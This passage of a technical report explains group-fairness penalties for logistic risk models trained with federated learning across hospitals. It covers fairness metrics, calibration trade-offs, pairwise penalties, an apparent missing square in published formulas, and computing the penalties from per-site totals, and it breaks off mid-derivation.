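# Group-fairness penalties in federated learning across hospitals

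## Background: shared training and measures of group fairness

Federated learning trains one model across several institutions, which exchange parameters or totals instead of records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for mobile phones, where photos and messages were too private or too bulky to upload. Medicine has a similar problem. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) points out that there may be many patients, but their records are spread across many separate health systems that cannot easily combine them. Group fairness concerns whether a model treats groups of patients, such as women and men, alike. One way to promote it is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises.

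### A risk model

Logistic regression is among the simplest clinical risk models. *FairFML* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used it for patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital and restarted before they arrived. The model estimates each patient's chance of leaving hospital in good neurological condition. It has seven inputs, or features: age, whether the cause was cardiac, whether anyone saw the collapse, whether a defibrillator could treat the first heart rhythm, whether a bystander gave CPR, the response time in minutes, and whether the patient received adrenaline.

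Each feature $x_j$ has a weight $w_j$. The weighted sum is the patient's score, and a fixed curve turns the score into a probability:

$$s = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_7x_7, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

In an invented example, the constant $w_0$ is −2.5 and the weights are +1.8 for a treatable rhythm, +0.6 for a witness and −1.5 for adrenaline. A patient with a treatable rhythm, a witness, no adrenaline and zeros for the other inputs scores −0.1, which gives a 0.48 probability of a good outcome. An otherwise identical patient who received adrenaline scores −1.6, which gives a probability of 0.17. The user picks a threshold to turn these probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. At 0.3, the model predicts a good outcome only for the first patient, and at 0.5 it does so for neither.

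Training means finding the weights with the lowest total loss. The usual loss for one patient is $-\ln p$ if the outcome occurred and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it did not, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the outcome. If the outcome is recovery, a patient who recovers adds 0.11 to the total when the prediction was 0.9 and 2.30 when it was 0.1. The total is summed over all patients and does not include their group membership.

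The AUROC, a common summary of the result, is the probability that the model scores a random positive patient above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A positive patient is one who had the outcome in question, which is recovery in the cardiac arrest model and death in a mortality model.

### One round of FedAvg

Suppose the patients lie in $K$ hospitals, or sites, with $n_k$ patients in hospital $k$ and $n$ in all. The average loss over everyone is a weighted sum of the hospitals' own average losses $F_k$:

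$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w)$$

FedAvg, the method that McMahan and colleagues introduced, lowers this sum in rounds.

1. The server sends the current weights $w_t$ to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital makes one or more passes over its own records in small batches. After each batch it moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers its own loss.
3. Each hospital returns its new weights and keeps its records.
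4. The server averages what it receives, in proportion to the number of patients, and the next round begins.

If a hospital with 3,000 patients returns a weight of 2.0 for a treatable rhythm and one with 1,000 returns 1.2, the new shared weight is 1.8.

When every hospital takes exactly one step of length $\eta$ on all its data, averaging their weights gives the same result as one step on the pooled records, because $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w_t-\eta\nabla F_k(w_t)\right) = w_t-\eta\nabla f(w_t)$. With more local steps the equality fails, because each hospital's weights drift towards values that suit its own patients. But the extra steps reduce traffic, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with single steps.

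Federated training can be nearly as accurate as training on pooled records. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, trained a small neural network to predict deaths in 49 American hospitals. Plain FedAvg reached an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.818 for training on the pooled records. SCAFFOLD, a variant that corrects for client drift, reached 0.819.

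FedAvg gives every hospital the same model. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, looked instead for a good starting point, one that works well after each site has taken a step of length $\alpha$ on its own data:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F_k\left(w-\alpha\nabla F_k(w)\right)$$

In Per-FedAvg, each hospital first takes a trial step. It computes the gradient at the resulting point, corrects it with second derivatives, and uses the result to update the weights it will send back. After training, each hospital takes the step again and keeps the result, so the hospitals end up with different models. The Per-FedAvg objective also weights all hospitals equally regardless of size, unlike the FedAvg objective.

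The survey *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) describes pFedMe, a later extension of this method that is more accurate than both FedAvg and Per-FedAvg. The benefit of local adaptation depends on the hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues tested its simplest form, one extra pass of local training on a finished shared model, and gained at most 0.002 in AUROC across the 49 hospitals. In a second federation, made up of one hospital's care units, with 79% of stays in a single unit, most methods gained 0.010 to 0.024.

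### How hospitals' patients differ

Machine learning researchers call data "non-IID" when one site's records poorly represent the records from all sites combined. The term covers several conditions that affect fairness in different ways.

Hospitals differ in the proportion of their patients who belong to each group. Li and colleagues had no real federation, so they split one registry into simulated sites. When they split it by race and ethnicity, the share of white patients ranged from 48.8% to 88.9% across sites. A site with few patients from a group provides little evidence about how the model treats that group, however good its records are.

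Hospitals also differ in outcome rate. Mortality ranged from 5.3% to 17.5% among the 49 hospitals, and the rate of good outcomes ranged from 7.5% to 12.6% across Li and colleagues' simulated sites. Some of this spread comes from differences in age and severity, which the features already capture. The rest belongs in the constant $w_0$, so a single shared constant will make predictions too high at some hospitals and too low at others.

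The hardest difference to handle is in how features relate to outcomes. One ambulance service might give adrenaline early to almost everybody, while another gives it only to patients who fail to respond to anything else. Receiving adrenaline would then indicate a much sicker patient in the second service, so no single weight for that feature would be right for both. Laboratory tests present the same problem. In the 49-hospital data, only 26% of stays had a lactate measurement in the first day, compared with 89% for the most common test. Tertulino and colleagues gave their model a marker for each missing test because a doctor's decision not to order one is informative, but what that decision indicates depends on local habit.

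In *MedFL-Stress*, Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) imposed controlled differences in scan appearance on a set of brain MRIs and trained models to outline tumours. Even a model trained on all the scans together had a gap of 0.055 between its best and worst site on the Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1. Training with FedAvg widened the gap by another 0.030. The pooled figure comes from a single training run, so this is only a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from federated training.

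### Measuring a gap between groups

The two standard measures are easiest to follow on a table. The counts below are invented, for a model that predicts good outcomes.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 600 |
| Good outcome | 40 | 120 |
| Good outcome, predicted positive | 24 | 84 |
| Poor outcome | 360 | 480 |
| Poor outcome, predicted positive | 36 | 72 |

Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. Here the model predicts a good outcome for 60 of 400 women (15%) and 156 of 600 men (26%). The demographic parity difference is 0.11, and the ratio (smaller over larger) is 0.58. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 indicates parity.

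Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to this measure in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A model can satisfy it by picking the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other, as long as it picks the same share of each group. The measure also rules out perfect prediction whenever outcome rates differ between groups. In the table, 10% of women and 20% of men recover, so a perfect model would have a difference of 0.10, hardly better than the flawed one.

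They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares only patients with the same outcome. The true positive rate, the share of good outcomes that the model predicts correctly, is 24/40 = 60% for women and 84/120 = 70% for men. The false positive rate, the share of poor outcomes that it wrongly predicts as good, is 36/360 = 10% for women and 72/480 = 15% for men. The equalized odds difference is 0.10, the larger of the two gaps. The equalized odds ratio is 0.67, the smaller of the two ratios (60/70 = 0.86 and 10/15 = 0.67).

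The difference here comes from the true positive rates, and the ratio comes from the false positive rates. This happens easily when positive predictions are rare. For example, false positive rates of 1% and 2% differ by only 0.01, which looks harmless, but their ratio is 0.5, which looks like a large disparity.

The abbreviation EOD is ambiguous. Li and colleagues use it for the equalized odds difference, while *FairBalance* (2021) uses it for the equal opportunity difference, which covers only true positive rates. Both are 0.10 in the table only because the true positive rates are further apart than the false positive rates.

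All these numbers are measured at one threshold. Hardt and colleagues note that if the scores of women and men with the same outcome have the same distribution, equalized odds holds at every threshold; otherwise the gap can grow or shrink as the threshold moves. AUROC does not measure this gap. Adding the same amount to every woman's score raises women's share of positive predictions but leaves the AUROC among women unchanged. Tertulino and colleagues report similar AUROCs for the two sexes and a lower AUROC for patients aged 65 and over than for younger patients (0.788 against 0.839). These AUROCs measure how well the model ranks patients within each group.

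### Calibration, and why it conflicts with equal error rates

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated. In the care-unit federation, one of Tertulino and colleagues' models, trained on data in which deaths were artificially multiplied, had an AUROC of 0.820 but gave survivors an average 72% chance of dying. Milder distortions are easy to correct overall. In the 49 hospitals, giving extra weight to deaths in the loss left predictions about 27 percentage points off on average. Refitting only a slope and a constant to the scores cut that to 0.6 points without changing the AUROC.

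Fairness requires the model to be calibrated within each group, so that about 20% of the women given a 20% risk have the outcome, and likewise for men. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that such a model can also give the same average probability to women and men who share an outcome only if the two groups have equal outcome rates or prediction is perfect.

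The core of the argument is short. Let $\mu$ be a group's outcome rate, $a$ the average predicted probability among its members without the outcome, and $b$ the average among those with it. Calibration makes the group's overall average prediction equal to $\mu$:

$$(1-\mu)a+\mu b=\mu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{a}{1-b}=\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same, and therefore so is $\mu$. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $a=0$ and $b=1$. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, so requiring only nearly equal averages and near calibration does not avoid the problem.

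Predictions cut at a threshold run into the same wall. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied risk scores for criminal defendants and tied the quantities together in one identity, where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates and PPV is the share of positive predictions that turn out right:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

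Return to the table and give women the men's error rates, 70% and 15%. The model now marks 28 women correctly and 54 wrongly, so a positive prediction is right for 34% of women and for 54% of men. Insist instead that it be right equally often, with the true positive rate still at 70%, and the identity forces the women's false positive rate down to 6.7% against the men's 15%. (Equal PPV at one threshold is a separate property from calibration. Chouldechova shows that a calibrated score can lack it.)

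Kleinberg and colleagues describe a fairness condition in which women and men with the same outcome have equal average scores. A penalty that pulls these groups' scores together pushes a model towards that condition. If outcome rates differ between women and men, a strong penalty is likely to make the model somewhat less well calibrated.

### Two meanings of "fairness"

Much of the federated learning literature uses "fairness" to mean equal performance between institutions rather than between patient groups. In a typical case, *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) trained a shared model on data from several hospitals and reported fairer results because the standard deviation of accuracy between hospitals fell from 3.21% to 1.42%. That figure does not measure differences between women and men. Two hospitals could each have an accuracy of 80%,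 giving a standard deviation of zero, even if the model was right for 85% of men and 70% of women at both.

*FairFedMed* (2025) calls fairness between institutions "site fairness", as distinct from "group fairness", while Li and colleagues call it "system fairness". *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) collected 231 works on fairness in federated learning, of which only 48 dealt specifically with groups of people. Health research is more evenly divided. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that 19 addressed fairness between institutions and 22 addressed fairness between patient groups, with some addressing both.

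In this report, fairness means fairness between patient groups. Equal performance across hospitals is also a reasonable goal, especially for a small hospital deciding whether to join. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi object in *Fairness in Federated Learning* that papers often leave unclear whether their definition of fairness protects the hospitals, which take part in training, or the patients, who bear the consequences.

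### How an ordinary federated model carries a gap forward

FedAvg minimises the average loss across all patients, weighting each patient equally. If men outnumber women and the features relate to the outcome differently for the two groups, the model weights that minimise this average will suit men better. Weighting hospitals by size adds to this disparity when the largest hospitals see an unrepresentative mix of patients, a danger that both Salazar and colleagues and Taik and colleagues stress. Leaving gender out of the model does not solve the problem, because other features are correlated with it.

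Local updates can also spread a gap from one site to the rest. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, tested this on US census records, with 51 parties defined by place and 1,000 training records each. For predicting income, the average equalized odds difference between the sexes was 0.146 when each party trained alone, 0.177 with pooled data and 0.198 with FedAvg. Joining narrowed the gap for parties whose own models had been the most unequal and widened it for those whose models had been the least unequal. Chang and Shokri traced the spread to a small share of the parameters, about 6% in some experiments. The more biased parties enlarged these parameters in their updates, and averaging passed the change on to every party. But FedAvg narrowed the gap between the sexes from 0.042 to 0.029 for public health coverage and from 0.092 to 0.059 for employment.

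## Choosing a pairwise penalty

The FedAvg loss does not depend on group membership, so a fairness penalty adds a term that does. Pairwise penalties build that term from cross pairs of one woman and one man. If the two had the same outcome, the model should give them similar scores. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) sets out a family of such penalties, which the federated studies of cardiac arrest later drew on. These penalties look similar when written out, but they behave very differently when the outcome is rare.

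### The loss and its three penalties

Berk and colleagues minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\ell(w)+\lambda f(w)+\gamma\lVert w\rVert$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $f$ is the fairness penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The last term keeps the weights small so the model does not fit chance patterns in the training data. Statisticians call it a ridge term when the norm is squared, as in the version Li and colleagues use.

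Gender enters only through $f$. The model does not use it as a feature, so a hospital needs to know it for training but not at the bedside. Berk and colleagues also tried fitting a separate model to each group, which barely improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on almost all of their six datasets. (These covered income, crime, reoffending, credit default, bar exams and prison sentences. None was medical.)

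Let $s_i$ be the score of patient $i$, $y_i$ the outcome, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of women and men. For a yes-or-no outcome, only pairs with the same outcome count. The individual penalty squares the score difference within each such pair and then adds up:

$$f_{\text{ind}}=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{\substack{i\in\text{women},\,j\in\text{men}\\ y_i=y_j}}(s_i-s_j)^2$$

The group penalty adds up the differences first, with their signs, and squares the result:

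$$f_{\text{grp}}=\Bigg(\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{\substack{i\in\text{women},\,j\in\text{men}\\ y_i=y_j}}(s_i-s_j)\Bigg)^2$$

The outcome-separated penalty, which Berk and colleagues call hybrid, does this once for each outcome $y$. It divides by the number of pairs with that outcome, where $n_{1y}$ and $n_{2y}$ count the women and men who had it:

$$f_{\text{sep}}=\sum_{y}\Bigg(\frac{1}{n_{1y}n_{2y}}\sum_{\substack{i\in\text{women},\,j\in\text{men}\\ y_i=y_j=y}}(s_i-s_j)\Bigg)^2$$

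In the first two formulas, the divisor $n_1n_2$ also counts pairs with different outcomes, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$. For a measured outcome, such as length of stay, Berk and colleagues weight each pair by $e^{-(y_i-y_j)^2}$. A pair whose outcomes are one standard deviation apart gets a weight of 0.37, and a pair two standard deviations apart gets 0.02.

All three penalties are convex when the score is a weighted sum of features, so adding one to the logistic loss doesn't create false minima where training could get stuck.

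### When differences cancel

Four invented patients are enough to separate the penalties.

| Patient | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | Good | 0 |
| Woman B | Poor | −1 |
| Man C | Good | +1 |
| Man D | Poor | −2 |

In each of two pairs, the woman and man have the same outcome. Woman A scores 1 below man C, and woman B scores 1 above man D. The group penalty adds these differences, −1 and +1, so it is zero. The individual penalty is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the outcome-separated penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.

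This model is perfectly fair under the group penalty. Yet its scores for the man who recovers and the man who does not differ by 3 points, while its scores for the two women differ by only 1 point. With a cut-off at a score of 0.5, the model correctly identifies the man who will recover but misses the woman who will.

Now suppose that all four patients recover, that the women score +1 and −1, and that the men also score +1 and −1. The two groups have identical scores, and both the group penalty and the outcome-separated penalty are zero. The individual penalty is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. A short calculation shows where this comes from. Over all pairs with outcome $y$, the average squared difference is

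$$(m_{1y}-m_{2y})^2+\sigma_{1y}^2+\sigma_{2y}^2$$

where $m_{1y}$ and $m_{2y}$ are the average scores of the women and men with that outcome and the $\sigma^2$ are the variances of their scores. Only the first term compares women with men. The other two penalise any spread of scores among patients of the same gender who had the same outcome.

Berk and colleagues present the individual penalty as the strong form of fairness, because an overestimate for one patient can never offset an overestimate for another. That is an advantage if the outcome shows what a patient deserved to score, but in medicine it often doesn't. A patient who recovered against long odds and a patient who was always likely to recover have the same outcome, and a good risk model should score them differently. The individual penalty pulls their scores together. Berk and colleagues concede that all their penalties are small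 for a perfect predictor, and so could be mistaken for odd measures of accuracy, but they reply that perfect predictors almost never exist. In a clinical model, imperfect prediction is a reason against the individual penalty, because the less predictable the outcome is, the more the penalty can suppress legitimate differences between patients' scores.

Berk and colleagues' individual penalty is also easy to use in R, because Scutari's *fairml* package includes an adapted form of it, along with constraints based on demographic parity and equality of opportunity. Users can also supply functions for their own definitions of fairness.

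### How much each outcome counts

The group penalty has a weakness that its formula hides. Take the quantity inside the square and call it $D$. Among patients with outcome $y$, each woman's score appears once for every man with that outcome, and each man's score once for every woman. The sum over pairs therefore collapses to the counts and averages of the cells, a cell being all patients who share a group and an outcome:

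$$D=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_y n_{1y}\,n_{2y}\,(m_{1y}-m_{2y})$$

$D$ adds the score gap among patients with good outcomes to the gap among patients with poor outcomes, and weights each gap by its number of pairs. The number of pairs for an outcome is the product of the two groups' patient counts, so a rare outcome gets much less weight than its share of patients.

In Li and colleagues' cardiac arrest cohort, 793 of 7,425 patients (10.7%) had a good outcome. If that rate is the same in women and men, good-outcome pairs make up 0.107² = 0.011 of all cross pairs and poor-outcome pairs 0.893² = 0.797. There are about 70 poor-outcome pairs for each good-outcome pair, so good outcomes carry 1.4% of the weight. Suppose women who recover score 0.7 below men who recover, enough to turn a 50% prediction into 33%. If women who do not recover score just 0.01 above the corresponding men, the two gaps cancel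 and the group penalty is zero.

The rates for women and men are not equal. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) split the same cohort into four simulated sites and four racial and ethnic groups. Good outcomes were rarer among women than among men in 14 of the 16 combinations. This difference makes the imbalance slightly worse. If 8% of women and 12.5% of men had good outcomes, the overall rate would still be 10.7%, and those outcomes would carry 1.2% of the weight.

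A gap in the true positive rate therefore has little effect on the group penalty, which mostly controls the score gap behind the false positive rate. The group penalty weights outcomes even more unevenly than a penalty on the difference between women's and men's overall average scores, which would give good outcomes a weight of 10.7%.

The outcome-separated penalty corrects this. Dividing by $n_{1y}n_{2y}$ cancels the counts and leaves

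$$f_{\text{sep}}=\sum_y (m_{1y}-m_{2y})^2$$

A gap of 0.7 among recovering patients now adds 0.49 to the penalty, whether they make up 1% or half of the cohort. Berk and colleagues add that the two terms can have different weights when one outcome matters more.

The correction makes the penalty less precise. Li and colleagues' smallest simulated site had 85 good outcomes among 1,074 patients and used 70% of its data for training. If women and men had good outcomes at equal rates, the training data would include about 23 women and 36 men with good outcomes. If the scores in each of these groups have a standard deviation of 1.5, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 0.40. Half of the penalty would then depend on a gap that could easily be 0.4 by chance. Giving the good-outcome term a lower weight is a sensible compromise at a small site, but that weight should be chosen deliberately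 rather than result from counting pairs. The conflict with calibration that Kleinberg and colleagues proved also applies more directly to the outcome-separated penalty, because this penalty pushes the groups toward equal average scores at both outcomes.

FedIDA, a method by Wu and colleagues, reaches a similar balance by resampling the training data before each update until every cell has the same size. It randomly drops patients from large cells and fills small ones with copies of real patients plus a little random noise. With two groups and equal cells, $D$ becomes a quarter of the sum of the two gaps, so both outcomes count equally. But gaps in opposite directions still cancel, as they did for the four patients in the table, and making noisy copies of 23 women adds no information to the data.

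The outcome-separated penalty is the better default when the outcome is rare. The group penalty suits cases where the outcome is common or false positives are the main concern.

### Why a strong penalty can leave a useful model

In logistic regression the score is a weighted sum of features, so a cell's average score is the same weighted sum of its average features. Putting this into the formula for $D$ gives

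$$D=v\cdot w,\qquad v=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_y n_{1y}\,n_{2y}\,(\bar x_{1y}-\bar x_{2y})$$

where $\bar x_{1y}$ and $\bar x_{2y}$ are the average features of the women and men with outcome $y$. The constant $w_0$ drops out because it is the same for everyone. The vector $v$ depends only on the data and stays fixed throughout training. The group penalty is $(v\cdot w)^2$. It restricts the weights along one direction and leaves all others alone.

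The invented cardiac arrest model has weights of +1.8 for a treatable rhythm and −1.5 for adrenaline. Suppose that, among patients with the same outcome, fewer women than men had a treatable rhythm and fewer received adrenaline, so that $v$ is −0.10 for rhythm, −0.06 for adrenaline and zero for everything else. Then $D$ = −0.18 + 0.09 = −0.09, and women score lower on average. A very strong penalty forces $D$ to zero, which weights of +1.2 and −2.0 achieve. The new model relies less on rhythm, which favours men, and more on adrenaline, which favours women. It still uses both features to rank patients, and the penalty does not constrain its weights for age, witness and the other features. However, receiving adrenaline now lowers any patient's score by 2.0 instead of 1.5, whether the patient is a woman or a man.

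With seven features, a huge $\lambda$ leaves six free directions under the group penalty. The outcome-separated penalty leaves five because it has one vector for each outcome. The individual penalty penalises every direction in which patients with the same outcome vary. In practice they vary in all directions, so a huge $\lambda$ drives every weight to zero and gives all patients the same prediction.

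Berk and colleagues report that on all six datasets the models converged to the best constant predictor as $\lambda$ grew. This is puzzling for the group penalty. A constant minimises all of their penalties, as they point out, but any other model with $v\cdot w=0$ also minimises the group penalty, and one more accurate than the constant would have a lower loss.

Their appendix suggests an explanation. They chose $\gamma$ by cross-validation for each $\lambda$, and the chosen $\gamma$ rose with $\lambda$. Cross-validation scored each candidate by the loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty on held-out patients. These patients have a slightly different $v$, so weights that bring the penalty to zero on the training data leave it above zero on the held-out data, and a large $\lambda$ magnifies the difference. The surest way to reduce it is to shrink all the weights. Two details would have strengthened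 the effect. Berk and colleagues computed the penalties on a random sample of pairs, only twice as many as there were people in the smaller group, which makes $v$ noisier. They also print the norm of the weights without a square. With that norm, a large enough $\gamma$ sets every weight to exactly zero, whereas a squared norm would only make the weights small.

They also observed that the group penalty was more prone to overfitting than the individual penalty and tended to end up with a larger $\gamma$, which fits this explanation. So the constant models probably result from the tuning, at least under the group penalty. Raising $\lambda$ while holding $\gamma$ fixed would show the effect of a strong penalty by itself.

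This analysis changes if the model uses gender as a feature or is a neural network. When gender is a feature, its entry in $v$ is about 0.8 at the cohort's outcome rate, probably the largest entry, and the model can satisfy the penalty by adding a fixed bonus to every woman's score. Whether a hospital may do that is a legal and clinical question. A neural network, which Wu and colleagues also trained, has no fixed $v$, because training keeps changing the features from which the last layer computes the score. Neither the convexity nor the count of free directions therefore carries over to a neural network.

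### A missing square in the published formulas

Li and colleagues say that their method, FairFML, uses a group penalty consistent with Berk and colleagues. The formula they print, however, has no square:

$$f(w)=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{\substack{i\in S_1,\,j\in S_2\\ y_i=y_j}}(s_i-s_j)=v\cdot w$$

Without the square, the printed formula does not measure unfairness. In the example above, $D$ is −0.09 if women are group 1, so minimising the formula would make $D$ more negative and widen the gap. If men are group 1, $D$ is +0.09, and minimising the formula would narrow the gap at first but then push $D$ past zero. This is because the formula's gradient, $v$, is constant, whereas the gradient of the squared penalty, $2(v\cdot w)v$, shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

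The unsquared formula also has no lower limit. The logistic loss counteracts this, but it grows at most in proportion to the weights, so above some finite $\lambda$ the sum of the two has no minimum. Adding the squared ridge term restores a minimum, but a distant one. Leaving the logistic loss aside, it lies at $w=-\lambda v/(2\gamma)$, which is between 22 and 395 times $-v$ for the values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ that Li and colleagues report. Their training stopped after ten rounds and may not have come near it. They correctly note that the combined loss remains convex, but this is because the penalty is linear, and the loss would also be convex with the penalty's sign reversed.

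The most likely explanation is a misprint. Li and colleagues report gaps that mostly narrowed, as they would under the squared penalty. But the gaps could also have narrowed under the unsquared penalty if men were group 1 and $\lambda$ was moderate.

A paper by Wu and colleagues, which shares several authors with FairFML, extends the penalty to any number of groups, but omits the square and sums over all groups $k\neq k'$. Read literally, this formula counts each pair of patients twice, once as woman minus man and once as man minus woman. The two differences cancel, so the penalty is zero for every model.

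Counting each pair of groups only once avoids that, but then the order of the groups matters. With eight groups defined by race and gender and resampled to equal size, the groups' average scores enter the sum with coefficients 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. Training would push down the scores of the first group listed, push up those of the last, and barely change those in the middle.

This formula is harder to explain as a slip, because Wu and colleagues argue that their penalty is convex as a weighted sum of linear terms, which describes the version without the square. But their results changed with $\lambda$, which suggests that the penalty was not exactly zero, although the change could also have come from their algorithm retuning $\gamma$ for each $\lambda$. Both papers refer readers to code on GitHub, but their text alone doesn't show which penalty either study used.

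Some researchers deliberately use a signed penalty. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) subtracts each group's true positive rate, computed from predicted probabilities, from that of a reference group. According to the paper, at extremely large penalty weights, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0 for everyone in the reference group and 1 for everyone else. Such a penalty can work if the modeller knows beforehand which group is worse off and keeps the weight low enough not to reverse the gap.

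Squaring each comparison removes both requirements. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds up the squared differences between the average scores of every two groups. The order of the groups no longer matters, and counting each pair twice merely doubles the total. That penalty ignores outcomes, but applying it within each outcome gives a version of the outcome-separated penalty for several groups:

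$$\sum_y\sum_{k<k'}(m_{ky}-m_{k'y})^2$$

The pairwise penalty becomes harder to satisfy as the number of groups grows. Requiring equal averages across eight groups imposes seven conditions for each of the two outcomes, so a model with seven features has to meet fourteen conditions. With a very large $\lambda$, generally only a constant predictor would meet them all.

Anyone with access to an implementation can quickly check whether the penalty is squared by swapping the two group labels and recomputing it on the same patients. The value stays the same if the penalty is squared and changes sign if it isn't.

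### Score gaps and decision gaps

The penalties compare average scores, whereas the equalized odds difference and the demographic parity difference compare the shares of patients whose scores pass a threshold. Those shares affect care, but training cannot easily work on them directly. As the weights change slightly, the share of women above the threshold stays constant until one woman crosses it, and then it jumps. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so training has no direction to follow. *FedFACT*, a method for controlling group fairness in federated learning, treats the non-differentiability of fairness criteria as a basic obstacle. Average scores are a convenient substitute because they change smoothly with the weights.

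The substitute can miss a decision gap or penalize a model that has none. Suppose that among patients with poor outcomes, women's and men's scores both average −2 and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 1.5 for men. The score gap is zero, but at a threshold probability of 0.5 (a score of 0), the false positive rate is 2% for women and 9% for men. At a threshold of 0.3 the rates are 12% and 22%, and at 0.12 both are about 50%, so the decision gap disappears. If instead every woman with a poor outcome scored −3 and every man with a poor outcome scored −1, the outcome-separated penalty would be at least 4, but neither group would have any false positives at a threshold of 0.5.

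The scale of the scores adds to the problem. Lowering a patient's score from −6 to −8 changes a group's average as much as lowering it from +1 to −1. The first change reduces the predicted probability from 0.2% to 0.03%, which will not change any decision, while the second reduces it from 73% to 27%.

A model can also reduce the penalty without changing any decisions. Halving all its weights, including the constant, halves every score and cuts the group penalty to a quarter of its value, but predictions at a probability threshold of 0.5 stay the same. This usually increases the logistic loss, because the probabilities become less accurate, but the stronger the penalty, the less that increase matters in comparison. A fall in the penalty during training is therefore poor evidence that the decisions have become fairer.

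A penalty on average probabilities would limit the influence of extreme scores, since probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The kidney disease study uses this kind of penalty and describes its loss as convex. The loss is convex as a function of the predicted probabilities, but in logistic regression each probability is an S-shaped function of the weights, so the loss is not necessarily convex in the weights.

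Other penalties compare the whole distribution of scores. *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* (Rychener, Kuhn and Hu, 2025) uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the groups' averages over a class of functions of the score. If the class contains only the score itself, the squared discrepancy is the squared gap between average scores. A richer class also detects differences in spread, such as the one between the two bell curves. *Group Fair Federated Learning via Stochastic Kernel Regularization* instead penalises statistical dependence between predictions and group membership, which makes its optimisation problem non-convex.

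## Computing the penalty without sharing records

A pairwise penalty compares every woman with every man who had the same outcome, but in a federation most of these pairs span two hospitals. Suppose $K$ hospitals are equally large and treat similar patients. Each has $n_1/K$ of the $n_1$ women and $n_2/K$ of the $n_2$ men, so it can form $n_1n_2/K^2$ pairs from its own records. Together, the hospitals can form $n_1n_2/K$ of the $n_1n_2$ pairs, or one in $K$. They therefore miss three quarters of the pairs when there are four sites and 98% when there are 49.

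Averaging the hospitals' own penalties does not replace the missing pairs. Rychener and colleagues proved that a penalty built on a distance that is zero only when two groups' predictions have the same distribution cannot always equal the weighted sum of the sites' separate penalties. Their proof does not cover the group penalty, which compares only averages, but the example below shows that it can also differ from that sum. The hospitals therefore have to exchange something besides model weights, though it can be very little.

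### Totals instead of pairs

Let $S_{1y}$ be the sum of the scores of all women with outcome $y$, and $S_{2y}$ the same for men. The group penalty is $D^2$, and $D$ depends only on the cells' counts and average scores. Since an average is a total divided by a count,

$$D=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_y\left(n_{2y}S_{1y}-n_{1y}S_{2y}\right)$$

The right side contains only counts and totals. Each hospital can compute these for its own patients in the four cells and send them to a server, which adds them up. From these eight numbers per hospital, the server can compute the group penalty $D^2$ over all pairs, including those that span two hospitals, without forming any pairs.

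Here is an invented example with two sites. Each cell shows the number of patients and their score total.

| | Site A | Site B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, good outcome | 10, total 10 | 5, total 3 | 15, total 13 |
| Women, poor outcome | 40, total −40 | 45, total −54 | 85, total −94 |
| Men, good outcome | 20, total 28 | 10, total 12 | 30, total 40 |
| Men, poor outcome | 30, total −24 | 40, total −40 | 70, total −64 |

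Good outcomes contribute 30 × 13 − 15 × 40 = −210, and poor outcomes contribute 70 × (−94) − 85 × (−64) = −1,140. Dividing their sum by the 100 × 100 cross pairs gives $D$ = −1,350/10,000 = −0.135, so the penalty is 0.0182.

The same formula gives $D$ = −0.128 for site A alone and −0.156 for site B alone. Neither the average of these values (−0.142) nor the average of their squares (0.0204) matches the pooled result. The error is small here because the two sites are similar.

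Computing the outcome-separated penalty requires no further numbers. Women with good outcomes average 13/15 = 0.87 and men 40/30 = 1.33, a gap of −0.47. The gap for poor outcomes is −0.19. The squares of the two gaps add up to 0.25.

For the individual penalty, each hospital also sends the total of the squared scores in each cell, $Q_{1y}$ or $Q_{2y}$. Multiplying out $(s_i-s_j)^2$ and summing gives

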